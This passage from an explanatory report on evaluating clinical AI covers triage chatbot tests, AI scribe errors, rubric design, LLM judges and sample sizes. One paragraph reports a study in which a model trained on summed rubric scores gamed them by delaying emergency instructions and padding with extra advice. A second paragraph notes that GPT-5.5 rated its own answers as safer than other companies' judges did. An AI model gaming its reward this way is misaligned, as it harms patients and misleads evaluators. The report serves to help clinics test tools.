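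The grading also depends heavily on the lead surgeon, who chose the cases, wrote the questions and graded every answer first. The nineteen reviewers then checked those grades, which makes agreement more likely, and the paper doesn't report how often they changed one. One author works for a company, FutrBridge, and the team may charge AI developers for testing on the 28 unpublished cases, which gives the team an interest in a test that current models fail.

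The score is also limited in scope. Nearly all the cases involve bones and joints, and each system had one attempt, with a single message and no follow-up. The tests used public chat services, whose faults in handling uploads affected the results, so a hospital product built on the same model could do better or worse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

These limits don't explain why all seven systems missed the same hidden fracture on a hip X-ray. The test is good evidence against relying on these chatbots to read difficult orthopaedic images, but it provides very little evidence about their use for chest pain in general practice.

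### A symptom checker on real telephone errors

Ilicki and colleagues tested a different kind of tool on the Swedish incident cases, in which telephone triage had gone wrong. The tool asks patients questions and applies fixed rules to the answers. Most Swedish regions offer it alongside the national telephone helpline. Seven physicians each played the patient in every case, for a total of 483 trials. The researchers excluded 93 of these, mostly because the physician had added or left out symptoms.

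| Advice compared with the national guidelines | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right urgency | 356 | 91% |
| Too urgent | 9 | 2% |
| Not urgent enough | 25 | 6% |

The reported "safety" of 94% is the first two rows combined, so the measure doesn't penalise excessive caution. About three-quarters of the trials called for immediate care, so a tool that told every patient to seek care immediately would have scored 100% for safety and about 75% for accuracy. As with sensitivity, setting a minimum for safety alone is therefore not enough.

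All 25 unsafe results came from 4 of the 64 cases. Two of these cases were nearly identical and described children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be a sign of diabetes. The guidelines call for care within a few hours, but the developers had deliberately set the tool to recommend care within 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs. In the other two cases, the tool did not ask a necessary question. Faults like these are much easier to trace and correct in a rule-based tool than in a chatbot.

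The 91% mainly measures how closely the tool follows the national guidelines, because the researchers marked its answers against the same guidelines its rules come from. They also excluded extremely atypical patients, and some of the researchers work for Platform24 Healthcare, a Swedish company.

The cases may also have been hard for reasons that don't affect software. Ilicki and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims against the helpline, which found that errors came mainly from staff who did not follow the guidelines or listen to the caller. A program that never skips a question will do well on cases where a nurse skipped one. *ClinEdge* instead selected cases that should be hard for models.

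### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on case descriptions, varying details such as a remark playing down the symptoms. The test became widely known for finding that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the test's figures come from 960 answers to 60 case descriptions. Three physicians had set the right urgency for each case, using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

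The chatbot also advised seeing a doctor in nearly 65% of the non-urgent cases, when home care would have been enough, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). But it correctly sent patients with a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta to hospital, Healthcare Brew (2026) reports.

The 52% is based on only 64 of the 960 answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published data include only four descriptions for which the emergency department was the single right answer. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each description had 16 versions, which gives the 64 answers. The chatbot got 33 of them wrong, and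 28 of those were about asthma.

The stroke, the allergic reaction, the meningitis and the torn aorta therefore didn't count towards the 52%. If the chatbot was right in all 32 versions of each, as it was for the torn aorta, including them would lower the figure to 17%.

Doctors also disagree about whether the asthma patient needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send that patient there, Medical Economics reports. The physician who checked the later study did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. The original answer has more support, since three physicians agreed on it, but the case would not belong on a clinic's no-failure list while doctors disagree this much.

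OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". It said the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and the test had forbidden such questions. The objection is fair, but it supports the product only if the chatbot asks the right questions when allowed to.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 language models by revealing patients' details in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers kept to that step, even though the prompt told the models to be brief and safe. The exact percentage is uncertain because another model classified the answers, and many of them mixed questions with advice.

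The objection is weaker for another finding, which concerns users who describe suicidal thoughts, because it is clear without a follow-up question that they need help. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show these users a crisis line, but it did so in only 4 of 14 scenarios. According to Mount Sinai, the message appeared less reliably when the user described a specific plan, which is the more dangerous situation.

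OpenAI has updated ChatGPT since the test. In June 2026 it said the free version's default model now performs comparably to its most advanced models on OpenAI's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). That doesn't show how the updated product would handle the asthma cases.

### The same cases with a different answer format

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They couldn't include ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

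| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right urgency, all 60 descriptions | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter from A to D | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | A letter from A to D | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the failure rate in emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. Most of the increase seems to come from how the answers were marked. In free text, the models typically told the ketoacidosis patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar or ketone test was high. Two AI judges had to turn this advice into a single letter and often chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". A clinic has to decide in advance whether "today, and to hospital if the test is high"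 is an acceptable answer.

The effect can also go the other way. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text runs. When they had to choose a lettered answer, each recommended it in only 0 to 6 of 25 runs.

The *ClinEdge* results support the same conclusion. Six patients in the test each appear in one multiple-choice question and one open question, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts across the seven systems. In 16 pairs (38%), the system passed one question and failed the other. It passed only the open question in ten of these and only the multiple-choice question in six. One patient with a neck problem accounts for six of the ten open-only passes.

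Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect of format is real, but they ran each question only once. Because the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same question on different dates, some of the 16 changes are probably random. Running each question several times in each format would show how many are.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three small open models. While a model was processing the case, its internal state distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats (AUC 0.95–1.00). The signal was weaker when the model had to choose a letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model turns its assessment into an answer more than it affects the assessment itself. Multiple choice raised the scores of two of the models and lowered the third's,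 so a clinic can't correct for the format with a fixed adjustment.

### How the choice of cases affects the score

A tool can also score well because the test cases leave out no relevant facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases that an AI model wrote and a psychiatrist checked. Each message contained every fact needed to judge the urgency, and the chatbots recommended too little urgency in only 23 of 415 emergency trials.

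| Test | Source of the cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Real patients expected to mislead a model | 21% of evaluations passed |
| Ilicki and colleagues | Real telephone errors, without extremely atypical patients | 91% right urgency |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Descriptions written by clinicians | 48% of emergency answers right, on four descriptions |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Complete psychiatric cases written by an AI model | 94% of emergency answers right |

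These tests used different tools and different cases, so the table can't show how much each affected the results. Results for a single product are more informative. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that the reported accuracy of one symptom checker, Symptomate, ranged from 11.5% to 77.8%. The studies differed in their cases, who entered the symptoms and how they decided the right answer.

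Error rates also differ between products. Weilnhammer and colleagues reported that OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, recommended too little urgency in 12.5% of its answers on the emergency cases from the ChatGPT Health test, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health. All of OpenEvidence's errors came from case descriptions without test results or other measurements. A clinic whose patients arrive without such results should therefore test a tool on cases that also lack them.

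Human results on the same cases make these scores easier to interpret. Kopka and colleagues report that people without medical training chose the right urgency in 47–62% of cases, so a tool with 70% accuracy might still help someone deciding alone at home. In the psychiatric study, 50 clinicians also rated the cases, and pairs who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. They agreed less often on intermediate cases, where the chatbots were also least accurate, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors on those cases may reflect real uncertainty about the right answer.

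### Using one AI to check another

A clinic might use a second AI tool to catch the first one's errors, but this works only if the two usually fail on different cases. In *ClinEdge*, two systems reached the same verdict 74.4% of the time on average, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were unrelated. Both numbers are high because every system failed most of the cases. The averages imply that when one system failed, a second also failed about 84% of the time, so it would have corrected only about one in six of the first one's failures.

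The systems also tended to make the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most of them chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor is not really getting a second opinion. The multiple-choice evidence for this is somewhat weakened because the team took several of the wrong options from the systems' own answers to the open questions. That doesn't affect the evidence from the open questions, where the systems also shared misses, such as the hidden hip fracture.

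Two tools can miss the same patients because some patients are hard to diagnose. Suppose 1,000 people have a heart attack, and 50 of them have very unusual symptoms. Two tools each miss 2% of the ordinary patients and 80% of the unusual ones, so each misses 59 people. Both tools would miss about 32 of the same people, nearly all of them with unusual symptoms, compared with 3 or 4 if the tools' errors were unrelated. Adding the second tool would reduce the misses by almost half, but it would help least with the edge cases. It would also add false alarms if either tool's flag is enough to send someone to hospital.

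A second chatbot is even less likely to prevent unnecessary referrals. In the psychiatric study, all 15 chatbots tended to overstate urgency, which accounted for 97% of their errors. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also overstated urgency the most, which suggests that the chatbots differ mainly in their cut-off for treating a case as urgent.

Before relying on a pair of tools, a clinic should test both on the same edge cases and count the cases that both get wrong. It should use that count to decide whether the pair meets its minimum performance, because multiplying the two tools' error rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

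A tool that can leave a case undecided may be more useful than a second opinion. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of writing text. The best ones chose the right level in 72.1% of synthetic cases and agreed with an existing algorithm in only 56.1% of real ones, so they are not ready to replace a full triage system. But for about half of users, the best model could decide after only a few questions whether there was an emergency, with an error margin of 5%. The others would continue with the full set. At the chest-pain clinic, a GP could see the undecided patients first.

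## Requirements for AI that writes notes or gives advice

A clinic can count a triage tool's errors because the tool either flags a patient or doesn't. AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, and chatbots that advise patients are harder to score because they produce free text. Two good doctors would describe the same visit in different words, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no single correct paragraph to compare a model's with. A note also can't be counted as a true or false positive as a whole, because it can get the diagnosis right, get a dose wrong and omit an allergy.

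If a clinic scored an AI scribe against doctors' own notes, it would sometimes penalise the scribe for recording something the doctor forgot to write down. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged about 7 and 11 per note. These counts may overstate doctors' mistakes, because AI models did the checking to a strict standard and a concise note can properly leave things out.

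The recording or transcript is a better reference. Clinicians can write a rubric of separate questions about what the note should contain, then apply the familiar measures to each question. For example, if a GP told 100 patients to call an ambulance if their chest pain came back, the share of their notes that include this instruction is much like sensitivity.

### What AI scribes get wrong

In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were recordings with actors as patients, and the team wrote others. The team used two AI models to try to refute each of the 5,898 suspected errors that had passed a filter for importance, and a third to settle disagreements. Of the 565 notes, 31% had at least one confirmed error. The figure was 25% without invented names, sexes and dates, which a linked patient record might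 prevent.

| Kind of error | Share of 618 confirmed findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | 33% | A test still to be arranged appears as already done |
| Invented content | 29% | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination |
| Omission | 23% | The doctor's working diagnosis is missing |
| Misplaced or irrelevant text | 7% | Text appears under the wrong heading |
| Not classified | 7% | |

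Two types of error would worry a chest-pain clinic. In one consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In four others, a scribe recorded advice to seek urgent help as routine follow-up.

A limit on the total number of errors would count the error about the aspirin allergy the same as a misplaced heading, so the clinic needs separate limits for invented facts, omissions and unsafe advice. It can't take these limits from published error rates, because the share of each type of error depends on who counts them. Omissions made up 54–86% of errors in earlier audits, compared with 23% here.

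A doctor's signature on every note is a weak safeguard, though vendors often point to it. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. The clinic should set its limits as if many errors will get past the doctor who signs.

### A rubric for one visit

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has had chest pain for two days, mostly when she coughs. Her heart tracing is normal. The GP diagnoses a strained muscle, recommends paracetamol and books a check-up for the following week. The GP also tells her to call an ambulance at once if the pain comes on at rest or spreads to her arm. The AI scribe records all of this accurately except the ambulance advice, which it changes to "return if symptoms persist".

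| Item | Points available | Points for this note | Must pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint, when it began and what brings it on | 15 | 15 | |
| Examination and tracing, as the GP described them | 15 | 15 | |
| Working diagnosis | 15 | 15 | |
| Medicines and allergies, as the patient gave them | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Treatment, with the right dose | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Instruction to call an ambulance, and when | 10 | 0 | Yes |
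| Follow-up appointment | 10 | 10 | |
| Short, with everything under the right heading | 5 | 5 | |
| No finding, medicine or allergy that the visit doesn't support | none | met | Yes |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **Failed** |

With a pass mark of 85, the note would pass even though the patient's record no longer contains the advice that could save her life. HealthBench also lets points earned on some items offset points lost on others. Must-pass items prevent this, because a note that fails any of them is unacceptable whatever its total score.

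The clinic could instead make the instruction worth 20 points, so that no note could reach 85 without it. But if someone lowered the pass mark to 80, a note could pass without the instruction, and the clinic might not notice.

Graders also need to know what counts as keeping the instruction. "Ambulance if pain at rest or into arm" is short but complete, while "Safety advice given" is not enough because the next doctor can't tell what the patient was told.

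Summed scores can do more damage when developers train a model on them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (Abou Mrad et al., 2026), a study of two small models, reports that a model rewarded with a summed score could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate after training, judged by physicians' criteria that the training had not used. A clinic should therefore ask whether the vendor trained the tool on a summed rubric, and should not share its own must-pass items with the vendor.

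### How many failed notes to allow

The must-pass items decide whether one note is acceptable. The clinic still has to decide how many unacceptable notes it will tolerate from the tool. Its floor might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Error | Most the clinic will accept in the test |
|---|---|
| Another patient's details in the note | None in 300 notes |
| Emergency instruction missing or weakened | None in 100 notes of visits where the GP gave one |
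| Invented allergy, medicine or examination finding | 3 in 300 notes |
| Other omission that could change treatment | 9 in 300 notes |

Even if a clinic finds no errors in 100 notes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, so it has to test more notes if it wants more certainty.

Probably none of the three scribes in *One note in three* would meet these limits. Even the best had a confirmed error in 21% of its notes, and 77% of all the graded errors fell in the most serious class of a written severity scale. Doctors' notes might not meet the limits either. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits.

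The clinic should therefore score some of its GPs' own notes with the same rubric before it sets the limits. If the GPs leave out the emergency instruction in 8 notes out of 100, an AI scribe that leaves it out in 2 would be an improvement, but a limit of zero would rule out the scribe. The clinic could instead allow 2 omissions per 100 notes and have the GP confirm the instruction on screen before signing. A limit of zero makes most sense for errors that doctors hardly ever make, such as mixing up two patients.

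### Limits for advice

When a tool recommends tests or treatment, several plans may be acceptable. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, grades each plan by how far it departs from published guidance. A plan gets four points if it is acceptable, three for a minor deviation, two for a moderate one and one for a major one.

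An average of these grades can mislead in the same way as a summed score. Suppose one tool gives 70 acceptable plans and 30 with minor deviations, while another gives 90 acceptable plans and 10 with major deviations. Both average 3.7, but a clinic that accepts no major deviations would reject the second tool.

The share of acceptable plans is also a poor floor by itself because doctors may fall well below it. In the same study, nine primary care physicians wrote acceptable plans for 50.5% of scenarios unaided and 70.0% after reading AI recommendations, so a requirement of 95% would be far above what they achieved either way. A clinic would do better to limit serious deviations strictly and compare the rest of the AI's performance with that of its own doctors. It also has to use its own country's guidelines, since recommendations can differ between countries. The Google team built 731 scenarios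 from differences between the American and international editions of one reference work.

### An AI agent built into health records

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe, an agent inside Canvas Medical's electronic health record system. Hyperscribe transcribes a visit in short pieces as it happens, works out what the clinician intends, and turns that into chart entries, such as a new diagnosis or a medication order. An error can therefore affect diagnoses and orders as well as the wording of a note.

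Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits. For each case, two clinicians worked separately through the same steps:

1. They read the transcript and the patient's history.
2. They compared three to five outputs from different versions of Hyperscribe and chose the best and the worst.
3. They wrote criteria for what Hyperscribe should have produced, and gave each a weight.
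4. An AI judge scored the best and the worst output three times each. The rubric was valid only if the lowest score for the best output was above the highest score for the worst.

The study used 1,646 of these rubrics. Clinicians reported spending a median of 18 minutes per case, with a range of 5 to 30. At that pace, two GPs who each wrote rubrics for 100 of their clinic's visits would need about 60 hours in total.

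The clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up and orders for scans, and the criteria they wrote for these tended to be too generic. They also struggled to write criteria for patients' emotions, and for visits in which the clinician told a personal story that Hyperscribe then recorded as the patient's history. When two notes were almost equally good, some felt they were inventing a difference to satisfy the scoring rule. The difficulty with follow-up is the most worrying for a chest-pain clinic, because the emergency instruction belongs in that part of the plan.

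The validity check doesn't solve that problem. If the best and worst notes both kept the emergency instruction, a rubric that didn't mention the instruction could still rank them correctly, but it would then give full marks to a later note that left the instruction out. A clinic that uses this method should write its must-pass items first.

| | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
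| Median score | 83–84% | 94–95% |
| Score that a quarter of notes did not exceed | 50–58% | 80–81% |

The improvement came when Canvas switched to newer underlying models, and changing the prompts made little difference. A median of 95% is good, but a quarter of the notes scored about 81% or less. The totals don't show whether those notes lost points for style or for something dangerous.

Clinicians who used Hyperscribe with patients also sent in 107 comments. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September 2025 to 30% in December. The paper lists "cross-patient data contamination", with an unclear cause, as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation. One such event would mean the tool fails the minimum requirement above, but a median score would not show it. Canvas paid for the study and employs several of its authors, so a buyer should ask for the failure counts on each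 critical item.

Rubrics written by an AI model cost about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a companion paper, compared how the two kinds of rubric ranked the same notes, scoring agreement on a scale where 1 means an identical order. In later experiments, clinicians agreed with the model at 0.42–0.46 and with each other at 0.38–0.43. Agreement was low partly because the notes had become so good that there was little left to rank. A clinic could reasonably let a model draft the ordinary rubric items and have its clinicians write the must-pass ones.

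### Why agreement is the wrong test for an AI judge

Someone also has to apply the rubric to every note. *Artificial Authority*, a review of the field, describes a study in which an AI judge took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about 10 minutes. A clinic that tests hundreds of notes, or a vendor that produces a million a week, will want to use an AI judge.

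A judge that sorts notes into safe and unsafe is a diagnostic test for unsafe notes, so it has a sensitivity and a specificity. Vendors more often report the judge's rate of agreement with clinicians, which can be very misleading. The next table fills in an example that Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed, in which a judge checks whether each of 100 notes kept an emergency instruction.

| | Half the notes are unsafe | Few notes are unsafe |
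|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe notes missed | 5 | 5 |
| Safe notes flagged by mistake | 5 | 5 |
| Safe notes passed | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, the judge misses every unsafe note but still agrees with clinicians 90% of the time, because nearly all the notes are safe. Good scribes make few serious errors, so a judge of their notes can usually reach high agreement even if it misses every unsafe one.

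Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, helps expose the problem. It is 0.80 in the left-hand column and slightly below zero in the right-hand column. But when failures are rare, kappa can be too uncertain to use. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, human raters gave 98.2% of 110 chatbot answers the same grade on clinical risk. Kappa was 0.49, with a margin of error from just below zero to 1. The clinic needs counts of caught and missed failures from a test that includes enough failures.

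### What studies of AI judges have found

AI judges detect missing facts less reliably than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues took notes that matched their transcripts, removed one fact from each, and had eight judge designs score both versions. Depending on the design, the judges scored the complete note higher in 50–63% of pairs, counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added or altered a fact instead, the figure was 79–94%.

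In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note. Under that condition, none of the eight designs could identify notes with omissions at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Two of them flagged about 41% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones. These judges answered without reasoning first, which may have lowered their accuracy. A model from another company flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes with few false alarms.

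The most effective remedy was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This caught 37% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. If 40 of 1,000 notes lacked something important, this judge would find about 15 and pass the other 25.

This is another reason to write specific items. A judge should do better when asked "Does the note tell the patient to call an ambulance if the pain comes on at rest?" than when asked "Is anything important missing?", because the first question specifies the fact to look for. The clinic still has to measure how much better.

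Language models used as judges can also pass unsafe advice. In *Large language models as judges for clinical generative AI evaluation*, Gershon and colleagues (2026) tested them on a decision-support system for children's medicine. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, but passed 89–100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe when they had to answer pass or fail. A clinic therefore has to test a judge with the exact question and answer format the clinic will use.

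The wording of the judge's instructions matters just as much. For *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to refute an error if it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. Neither figure is the true one, although two clinicians who looked at 13 of the errors that the strict reviewers had rejected thought all 13 were genuine. A clinic therefore learns very little from a vendor's error rate if the vendor doesn't also report the judge's instructions.

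Some judges are too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one judge flagged 53 of 120 answers (44%), including all 8 that most physicians considered unsafe, so only 15% of its flags were correct. Clinicians could still use it as a first filter and read 53 answers instead of 120, but with only 8 unsafe answers in the test, its true sensitivity could be as low as about two-thirds.

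LLM judges do better when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models matched the expert panels' scores better than a second human panel did, although the two were nearly level on safety. But in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, judges reviewing chatbot conversations about suicide caught only 77–85% of what clinicians agreed had a high potential for harm. Good results on one criterion therefore don't carry over to another, and *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

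### A floor for the judge

The clinic can write a requirement for the judge as it would for any other test. This example, again with invented numbers, covers only the emergency instruction.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Test notes | 100 without the instruction and 200 with it; GPs label them without seeing the judge's verdict |
| Sensitivity | The judge flags at least 95 of the 100 |
| Specificity | The judge passes at least 190 of the 200 |
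| Set-up | The clinic fixes the model version, instructions and rubric before the test |
| Independence | The judge's model comes from a different company than the scribe's |
| Checks during use | GPs read a random sample of the notes that the judge passes |

Few clinics will have 100 real notes that lack the instruction, but they can make some by deleting the instruction from good notes. They should check the edited notes carefully. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

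Some evidence supports the rule that a model's judge should come from a different company. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it judged its own answers and near the bottom when other companies' models judged them. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a Gemini model to grade Gemini's plans. They calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings, which reduces the concern, but a buyer comparing Gemini with a rival would still want a judge from another company.

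For a must-pass item, one judge's objection should be enough to send a note to a GP. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a panel that accepted an answer when at least two of four judges did was no closer to the stricter clinician than the worst single judge was. Requiring all four to accept it roughly halved the number of answers that the panel passed but the clinicians would have rejected.

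The random sample matters because an AI judge can't refer a failure that it doesn't detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, and 13 of those studies had no validation by human experts.

### When the clinicians disagree

These tests treat clinicians' verdicts as the truth, but clinicians often disagree. In *Auditing what was said* (2026), Misrai and colleagues had an AI auditor check 124 urology consultations against guidelines, and three academic urologists then decided which of its flags were meaningful. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the urologists' agreement was only slight to fair, even though they had the same guidelines and transcripts. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist the researchers used as the reference.

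Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish disagreements that are errors from those that are defensible. Whether a note kept the emergency instruction is a matter of fact, so if two GPs disagree about it, one has probably overlooked a line, and they can settle it by rereading the note. The clinic can then apply a fixed limit to the settled answers, such as no failures in 100 notes.

Whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of taste. Suppose three GPs read the same 100 notes from an AI scribe and accept 70, 78 and 86 of them. If the minimum is 80, the scribe passes with only the third GP, and rereading the notes won't settle which GP is right.

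The clinic can account for differences in the three GPs' strictness by mixing in 100 notes that its own doctors wrote, without telling the GPs which are which. If they accept 60, 69 and 77 of those, each of them prefers the scribe's notes by about the same margin. The minimum for a question like this should be a comparison, such as "every grader accepts at least as many of the scribe's notes as of our own". If one grader accepts more of the scribe's notes and another accepts more of the doctors' notes, the clinic should treat the question as open.

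The same applies to a judge. One that accepted 97 of the scribe's 100 notes would be more lenient than any of the GPs. One that accepted 78 would be within their range but could be accepting the wrong notes, so the clinic also has to compare its verdicts with the GPs' note by note. If two GPs typically agree on 75% of the notes, the judge should agree with each GP about as often. A 95% requirement would demand more agreement than the GPs have with each other.

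Written definitions can reduce the disagreement. Fox and colleagues found that when two AI models graded how serious a missing fact was, they agreed barely more often than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written severity scale, kappa was 0.66, although that comparison also used different models and a larger set of facts. Two clinicians used the same scale, and all 32 of their grades were within one grade of the AI's.

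Test results can be misleading because a grader is unreliable. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, one of three physicians rated 5.8% of the answers in one set as unsafe and 87.8% in another, and gave nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers. The study excluded that physician's second set of ratings. The exclusion looks right, but removing a harsh grader can turn a failed test into a pass. The clinic should therefore write down before the test what would disqualify a grader, and keep the original ratings so others can check any exclusion.

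## From test results to a decision to adopt

A tool should pass a test only if the lower end of its margin of error, called the lower confidence limit, is above the performance floor. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of 90%, and a tool catches 222 of 240 patients who have the disease. Its measured sensitivity is 92.5%, but the true sensitivity could be as low as about 88%, so the tool does not pass. To pass, it would have to catch at least 226 of the 240, or 94%.

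### How many patients a test needs

A good tool can fail such a test through bad luck, so the hospital has to include enough patients to give it a fair chance. This formula gives the number of patients with the disease:

n = [1.96 × √(floor × (1 − floor)) + 0.84 × √(true × (1 − true))]² ÷ (true − floor)²

"True" is the sensitivity the hospital thinks the tool really has. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives a tool with that sensitivity an 80% chance of passing.

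| True sensitivity of the tool | Patients with the disease needed to show that it is above 90% |
|---|---|
| 92% | about 1,670 |
| 95% | about 240 |
| 98% | about 80 |

At the out-of-hours clinic, where 5% of patients with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome (ACS), finding 240 ACS patients means going through about 4,800 records.

Some errors should almost never happen. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is under 1%, testers need 299 cases in a row without an error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If testers find one error, they need 473 cases in total. If the clinic's limit is on the share of ACS patients missed, all 299 cases must be patients with ACS, and finding that many takes about 6,000 patients with chest pain. If the limit is on the share of cleared patients who have ACS, about 520 patients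 are enough, because the tool clears more than half of them.

A small set of edge cases gives only weak evidence of how often a tool fails. A tool that passes 20 out of 20 could still have a failure rate of nearly 14% on such cases, and even that figure assumes the 20 are a random sample of them.

The clinic's requirement of 98% sensitivity is almost impossible to prove locally. Even if the tool's true sensitivity were 99%, showing that it is above 98% would take about 1,300 ACS patients. If the clinic sees 200 people with chest pain a month, 10 of them with ACS, reaching that number would take nearly eleven years, so a clinic that insists on a floor of 98% will need data from many other sites. It could instead expect 98% and set the floor at 90%, which is still well above the 81% that GPs reached in the urgent-care study. It could then test the tool on 100 past ACS patients and pass it if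 it catches at least 96. A tool with a true sensitivity of 98% would pass about 95% of the time, and a tool at 90% only about 2% of the time.

### When a tool only has to be about as good

A hospital may accept a tool that is slightly less accurate than its current method if the tool is much faster or cheaper. It then needs to set a non-inferiority margin before the test, which is the largest loss of performance it would accept.

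Suppose the GPs and the tool assess the same 240 ACS patients. The GPs identify 194 and the tool 199, with 174 in common. The tool's sensitivity is 2 percentage points higher, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.4 points worse to 7.6 points better. The tool passes with a margin of 5 points, because a loss that large is unlikely, but fails with a margin of 3. Either way, the test hasn't shown that the tool is better than the GPs.

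The margin should depend on what patients would lose. A loss of 5 points would mean 2.5 more missed ACS patients per 1,000 people with chest pain. If a GP would accept 95 unnecessary referrals to find one more case, the tool would have to prevent about 240 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 people to make up for the missed cases. GPs like those in the urgent-care study make only about 200, so a 5-point margin is too wide for this GP.

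A finding of "no significant difference" from doctors doesn't show that a tool performs as well as they do, though vendors sometimes report it that way. A test with 20 patients will rarely find a significant difference even if the tool is much worse. Small losses can also add up across updates. If each new version is allowed to be 5 points worse than the last, performance could fall by 15 points after three updates, so the hospital should keep comparing new versions with its original method or with a fixed floor.

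### The IDx-DR trial

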